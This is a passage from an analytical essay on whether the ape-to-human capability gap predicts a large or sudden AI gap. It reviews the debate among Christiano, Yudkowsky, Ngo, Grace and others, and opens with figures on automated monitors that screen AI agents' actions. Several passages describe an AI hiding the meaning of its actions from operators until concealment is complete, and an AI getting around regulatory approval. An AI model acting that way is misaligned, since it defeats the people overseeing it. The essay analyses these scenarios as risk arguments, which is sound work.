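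The 30,000 figure is within a factor of four of the 104,000 in the example, but it covers agents on a single platform and doesn't measure how many the company's hardware could run. It also isn't evidence that the agents work as one group. Many may be doing unrelated tasks for different employees. They would then get more work done for the company without pooling much of what they learn.

People could not review that much activity. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. According to Mint, about 50 of these reach a human.

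## Whether the comparison with apes carries over to AI

Critics of the comparison with apes point out that the human mind evolved without a plan, over millions of years and only once, while developers build AI on purpose, test it constantly and train it on what people have written. Some of their objections, if correct, would mean that AI can't get as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees. Others would mean only that the gap opens gradually.

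### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised an influential objection in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Ngo, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)…*, quotes it at length. Christiano reasons that:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring. A chimpanzee gains little in this respect from better technology or from passing on knowledge.
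2. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at either could therefore have been available for a long time without spreading.
3. Once these skills began to pay off in the human lineage, selection favoured them and they improved quickly.
4. Developers want AI to be useful from the start, so they will adopt improvements as they find them, and usefulness should rise steadily.

Rohin Shah, who defends Christiano in the comments on Ngo's post, compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra. The student improves at algebra abruptly, having already learned most of the necessary skills over years of studying physics. But there was no jump in physics, the subject the student had been working on.

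When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that the target of selection doesn't change what evolution found. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals produced brains that later built nuclear power stations, without adding very many genes. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must improve its performance in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one too. He also denied that a slightly worse design must have only a slightly smaller effect. His example was Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

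Christiano accepted that individual projects make such jumps, but thought they were rare at the leading edge of a field where people already spend heavily, because the easy improvements have been made. He attributed the apparent jump in computer Go to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers.

Ngo doubts that developers will pursue every simple improvement. Much of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Developers also can't select directly for everything they want. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and its wider abilities were by-products. Such by-products might arrive as abruptly as a trait that evolution wasn't selecting for. An idea that developers find late may also make a bigger difference, because they have more computing power to use with it.

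Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue all simple, powerful changes to AI. If these are independent, the chance of both is 15 per cent. A commenter asked why Ngo hadn't moved further from Christiano's view, and Ngo answered that he wasn't confident these were the right questions. Other commenters pointed out that simple overlooked changes could support either side, since AI capabilities would jump only if developers happened to find one.

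Christiano's objection seems strongest for the AI industry as a whole. Customers and rivals soon notice a more useful model, and broad measures of capability have so far risen fairly steadily. The objection is weaker for particular abilities. It is also only about how quickly a gap would open, since steady improvement can still take AI far beyond the human level.

### Gains that happen only once

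Vinding identifies two steps from zero to one that separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, with the science it makes possible, and technology that improves over generations. Neither step can happen again. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so better physics could only refine those predictions, and biologists cannot discover evolution a second time.

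This measures progress by how much people can explain, but a capability gap is a difference in what minds can do. Knowing that mutations cause cancer is far from being able to cure it. A mind that could use that knowledge to find a cure would have gained a great deal of capability, even without making a discovery as fundamental as evolution.

Yudkowsky agreed in 2013 that a species can't cross the threshold of accumulating knowledge twice, but he doubted that humans are far past it. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly. If other minds could transfer a complete skill at once, humans might turn out to be 1 per cent over the threshold rather than 99 per cent.

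He also gave a reason why that might not help. Suppose a civilisation's output is its population multiplied by the share of its knowledge that members can pass on. A thousand beings who pass on 1 per cent would then produce more than a hundred million who pass on nothing, whose output is zero. But a thousand who pass on everything would produce only 1,000 units, while a hundred million who pass on 1 per cent would produce a million. The first 1 per cent can therefore matter more than the other 99. However, this result depends on there being so few perfect communicators. With equal populations, they would produce a hundred times as much as those who pass on 1 per cent, and an AI population need not be small, because developers can copy models cheaply.

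History gives Yudkowsky some support. The printing press and the Industrial Revolution brought large gains after speech and writing already existed, which would be hard to explain if speech or writing had supplied most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. Each invention is a one-time gain in that it can be invented only once, but people keep inventing new things. Yudkowsky suggests some further thresholds, such as the ability to rewrite one's own code or to follow very long chains of reasoning without error.

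Nobody has shown that any of these would matter as much as language did. Vinding's objection is therefore strong against a simple projection from apes to AI. If most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold once, that advantage is poor evidence that another fourfold increase in size would do the same. But the objection doesn't show that no thresholds remain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if such a young species had already crossed them all.

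### Learning from a culture that already exists

Human culture and the ability to learn from it grew together from small beginnings, whereas a language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing to learn from.

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had found the comparison with chimpanzees fairly convincing until he thought about the role of culture, since AI training won't include the same sharp shift to cultural learning. He also expected people to do whatever AI couldn't yet do, which would smooth out the effect of each new ability. He suggested that human ancestors would also have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

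Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* also attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. Most of what other animals learn is lost when they die, so human ancestors gained a great deal when they began to pass on what they had learned. Developers already keep data and trained networks from one generation of AI to the next.

Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages that human ancestors lacked. Brains can't merge or expand onto new hardware, while a developer might run more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was hard to make a trained neural network use more computation. His objection was reasonable in 2021 but is much weaker now, because reasoning models get better answers by doing much more computation before they reply.

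Yudkowsky also argued that complicated systems usually contain some thresholds, and that the future of AI looks smooth only because nobody knows the details yet. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but not evidence for any particular threshold. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that long-term memory or continual learning might be the missing capability instead.

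AI could go through its own version of the cultural jump if deployed models could reliably add what they learn to a shared stock of knowledge and learn from one another. Their skills might then start to grow over generations, as in Henrich's model of human groups. But the models would begin with most of what humans have written down, so the change might not be as dramatic as going from stone tools to science.

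Ngo's point about people filling the gaps holds only while people do much of the work. Christiano expects that by the time AI replaces the people in a process, they will be improving the output only modestly, so removing them won't cause a jump. Yudkowsky answered that this is a poor description of how cars replaced horses. Christiano's expectation may also be wrong for work in which a person has to approve every step. That person might improve the result only slightly but cause most of the delay, so removing the approval would greatly speed up the work.

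### A single case, seen by the species it produced

Writers on AI chose to compare humans with chimpanzees because the gap between them is so striking. By contrast, gorillas have far more cortical neurons than baboons, but their advantage in ability over baboons is much smaller than the human advantage over gorillas. A fair sample of primates would suggest that a modest change usually doesn't have a huge effect, though the human case shows that it can.

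Human evolution also doesn't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. Only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was, so it will always find that evolution succeeded in its own case, even if success was extremely unlikely and intelligence failed to evolve on countless other planets.

Yudkowsky explains the effect with an example about lockpickers, based on work by Carl Shulman, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. Many people each have five hours to open five locks in order. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Almost everyone fails, but the few who succeed tend to have spent about the same time on each lock. To finish at all, they must have opened even the hundred-hour locks unusually quickly, so we can't tell from their times which locks were hardest.

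By the same reasoning, if evolution had to get through a few steps this hard, they should be spread across the roughly four billion years of life on Earth. If there were five, the chance that a given one took less than six million years, the time since humans and chimpanzees split, would be about 5 × 6/4,000, or 0.75 per cent. The change from a chimpanzee-like ancestor to humans was therefore probably not one of them. Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion, though he allows that there may have been a very hard step much earlier.

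A step that is hard for evolution might be easy for an engineer. Freely rotating wheels are efficient but extremely rare in living things, because a half-formed wheel is of little use. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000 (2 × ln 500,000, divided by 0.03). An engineer can put a 3 per cent improvement into every copy of a program at once.

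If engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, Yudkowsky would be astonished to see them need another ninety to reach the human level, because evolution covered the second distance much faster. He may be right, but AI hasn't followed the order of primate evolution. Language models could write essays before they had many of the abilities that every ape has, so no stage of AI corresponds well to *Homo erectus*.

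In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles treats human intelligence as a one-in-a-billion event because only one of more than a billion species has achieved it. This greatly overstates how many species came close, since most were never anything like apes. Miles also argues that natural selection can't produce minds smarter than ours, because large groups held together by culture escape its pressure. Even if he is right, that limit wouldn't apply to minds designed by engineers.

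### Whether humans can already understand everything

Human minds may be general enough to think about anything that any other mind could. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. This resembles the computer science result that a simple computer with enough time and memory can simulate a much more powerful one.

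Yudkowsky's reply depends on the difference between simulating a thought and having it. His immortal person with a paper tape could simulate a mathematician without ever understanding linear algebra, because the person lacks a way of representing the subject that would let them think about it. Chimpanzees apparently can't represent the number 37 at all, and some people probably can't learn linear algebra. A mind that could quickly build a suitable representation for each new problem would have a large advantage over humans.

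The reply is convincing if capability means what a system can do with a given amount of time and resources. A method that takes 300 million years to produce an answer is useless to someone who needs the answer this week.

Vinding makes a more modest version of the objection. He quotes Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand humans because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that physics already sets limits on how much a computer built around a star could do. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would be as incomprehensible to humans as human politics is to chimpanzees. But a person can understand a system in outline without matching its abilities. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and roughly how a chess program works can still lose every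 game to it.

Human-level abstraction might also be enough to invent everything worth inventing, in which case smarter minds would gain little. Yudkowsky concedes that people can grasp every future technology they can currently imagine, but this is to be expected, since nobody can imagine in any detail a technology they couldn't grasp.

Christiano, by contrast, expects AI to become general while it is still weaker than humans in other ways, so generality alone wouldn't take it far past them. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true" but says the weaker stage might not last long, because an exciting early result could lead developers to use a hundred times as much computing power.

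### Why greater intelligence doesn't guarantee dominance

Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. Leopards kill chimpanzees. Among most animals, strength, numbers and speed of reproduction matter at least as much as intelligence. The first members of *Homo sapiens* didn't dominate the planet either, although they presumably had about the same mental potential as people today.

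Humans eventually came to control what happens to most large animals, through planning, technology and cooperation in large numbers. Chimpanzees have too little of any of these to do the same to mice. The comparison with mice therefore shows that a lead on tests isn't enough to bring control, not that intelligence has little effect on power. The lead has to include the abilities that bring control, and the more capable side needs a reason and an opportunity to use them.

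Yudkowsky thinks influence can have thresholds of its own. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. An AI that could get around the approval process might change a great deal. This shows how a small difference in ability could lead to a large difference in power. It also implies that human institutions can hold back quite a capable system.

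Apes are a poor guide to how well institutions would prevent a more capable AI from dominating people. Human ancestors never needed chimpanzees to supply their food, whereas AI depends on people for its electricity and chips. People can also see the danger and prepare for it, which chimpanzees could not do. These differences are a good objection to inferring dominance directly from greater capability, but they don't count against the capability gap itself.

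### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky's drawing of a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on one scale of intelligence has inspired another argument. People's brains are nearly identical, but people differ enormously in what they achieve. If tiny differences in design separate the least able people from the most able, the human range must be a very narrow part of the scale, and a steadily improving machine would cross it quickly.

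Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects the inference because the most able people may just have fewer faults in a shared design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, but it already has nearly all the engineering of a fast one. An inventor whose first car has just reached two miles an hour still has to work out that engineering, so he shouldn't expect to match the fast cars by evening. Likewise, a dead brain can closely resemble a living one, but nobody thinks a machine as capable as a dead brain is close to human intelligence.

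Harmful mutations could produce the range of human ability. Suppose people carry 100 on average, and each one lowers performance by 1 per cent. Someone with 80 would perform about 50 per cent better than someone with 120 (0.99^80 is 0.45, and 0.99^120 is 0.30). This difference depends on how often mutations appear and how quickly selection removes them, not on how hard it is to find a better brain design.

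Grace claims only that mutations might explain most differences between people, but that possibility considerably weakens the argument. Her reply doesn't show that machines will cross the human range slowly. An AI could be more like the broken rocket car than the inventor's first attempt. In some small language models, a few missing attention patterns held back an ability even though most of the machinery for it was already there.

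The time AI takes to cross the range of human skill is better evidence. Vinding dates the first computer victories over chess novices to the 1950s, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The other dates in the table are for well-known results, and the starting skill levels vary.

| Task | Starting level | At or above the best human level measured | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
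| Chess | Novice, 1950s | 1997 | Over 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, by the late 1980s | 2016–17 | About 30 years or more |
| Programming contests | Average competitor, 2022 | 2025 | 3½ years |
| Naming objects in photographs | Lightly practised person, 2013 | 2015 | 2 years |

The last two rows cover only part of the human range. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the average entrant in online programming contests. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. These were different contests, and neither result shows how long AI took to get from beginner to average. The photograph test is even more limited, because its human scores come from two people, one of whom had practised much more than the other.

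In Go, AI passed through the top of the human range quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that even this was slow enough to make him think the gap between the village idiot and Einstein was a little wider than he had believed. But he also thought the time AI takes to cross the human range was getting shorter.

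Part of the reason may be that developers now increase computing power faster. Vinding notes that the hardware for chess improved about a millionfold while machines crossed the human range. That is 20 doublings, which would take 40 years at one every two years. The computing power used for leading language models grew by about the same factor in nine years, from 2014 to 2023. Crossing the human range in another task could therefore require as large an increase in computing power as it did in chess, but take far less time.

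How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability also depends on whether we count the research. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started from random play and, after three days of training, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. But people had spent decades finding a method that could do this.

Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the human range is wide compared with the room above it. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's highest was 2,882, and a perfect player might reach about 3,600. On these figures, Carlsen is over 2,500 points above the beginner but only about 700 below perfect play. At least in chess, this is a serious problem for the view that nearly all the scale lies above Einstein. But chess may be unusual. Near-perfect players draw most of their games against each other, which squeezes their ratings together. Perfect play also sets a limit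 that no amount of intelligence can exceed, and science and engineering have no obvious equivalent.

Differences between people reveal little about how quickly AI will pass them. Machines have taken from a couple of years to more than four decades to cross the range of human ability on a task, and they have done it faster in recent cases. Language models also don't cross that range on every task at once. They have held humanlike conversations for years, yet in 2026 people still supervised all the AI-led research that Anthropic measured.

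### A large gap and a sudden one

Christiano doesn't deny that AI could become far more capable than humans, and writes that the main disagreement is about what happens before then. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth the world economy has experienced. Growth was roughly 3 per cent a year when he wrote.

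The steady progress he expects could also speed up dramatically. In the 2021 debate he described AI making all AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, the whole series would be over within a year. In practice, bottlenecks would interrupt it at some point, but someone outside the field might still find it hard to distinguish from a sudden jump.

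Yudkowsky argues that smooth changes to a system can have abrupt results when its output feeds back into it. If a chain reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next round, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. With an average of 1.001, there are about 22 billion.

How sudden this growth is depends on how long each round takes. Neutrons can go through thousands of rounds in seconds. If AI improved itself by the same 0.1 per cent per round, and each round took three months, it would need over 170 years to double its ability. Crossing the threshold would then make eventual growth certain, but a sudden takeoff would also require large improvements or short rounds.

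An AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its abilities improve only slightly. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. If it had goals they would oppose, it would have good reason to wait, because they would probably catch it if it acted. If it then became slightly better at concealment and was confident of hiding everything, it might act at once.

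Human evolution is weak evidence about how quickly AI will improve. Yudkowsky observes that people took 10,000 years, a moment in evolutionary time, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He suggests that a mediocre self-improving AI might therefore appear only a month, or even an hour, before a great one. This assumes that AI development has the same proportions as evolution. By similar reasoning, the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split are 0.15 per cent of the history of life. The same share of 70 years of AI research is about five weeks, but only the arithmetic connects the two periods.

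Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep the economic effects small even if abilities jumped, and said he wouldn't be very surprised if AI coding tools either stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who allows for both outcomes can't claim that events proved him right. That seems fair, so the fairly steady progress since then supports Christiano a little but doesn't refute Yudkowsky.

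Yudkowsky and Soares now say their case for danger requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses humans, not that takeoff is sudden, though they think a sudden takeoff is fairly likely. In their view, thresholds matter mainly because they could shorten the warning. If nobody knows where the thresholds are, waiting to respond until AI is slightly better than people at everything could leave very little time. Christiano's view implies earlier signs of trouble, but possibly only a few years of warning.
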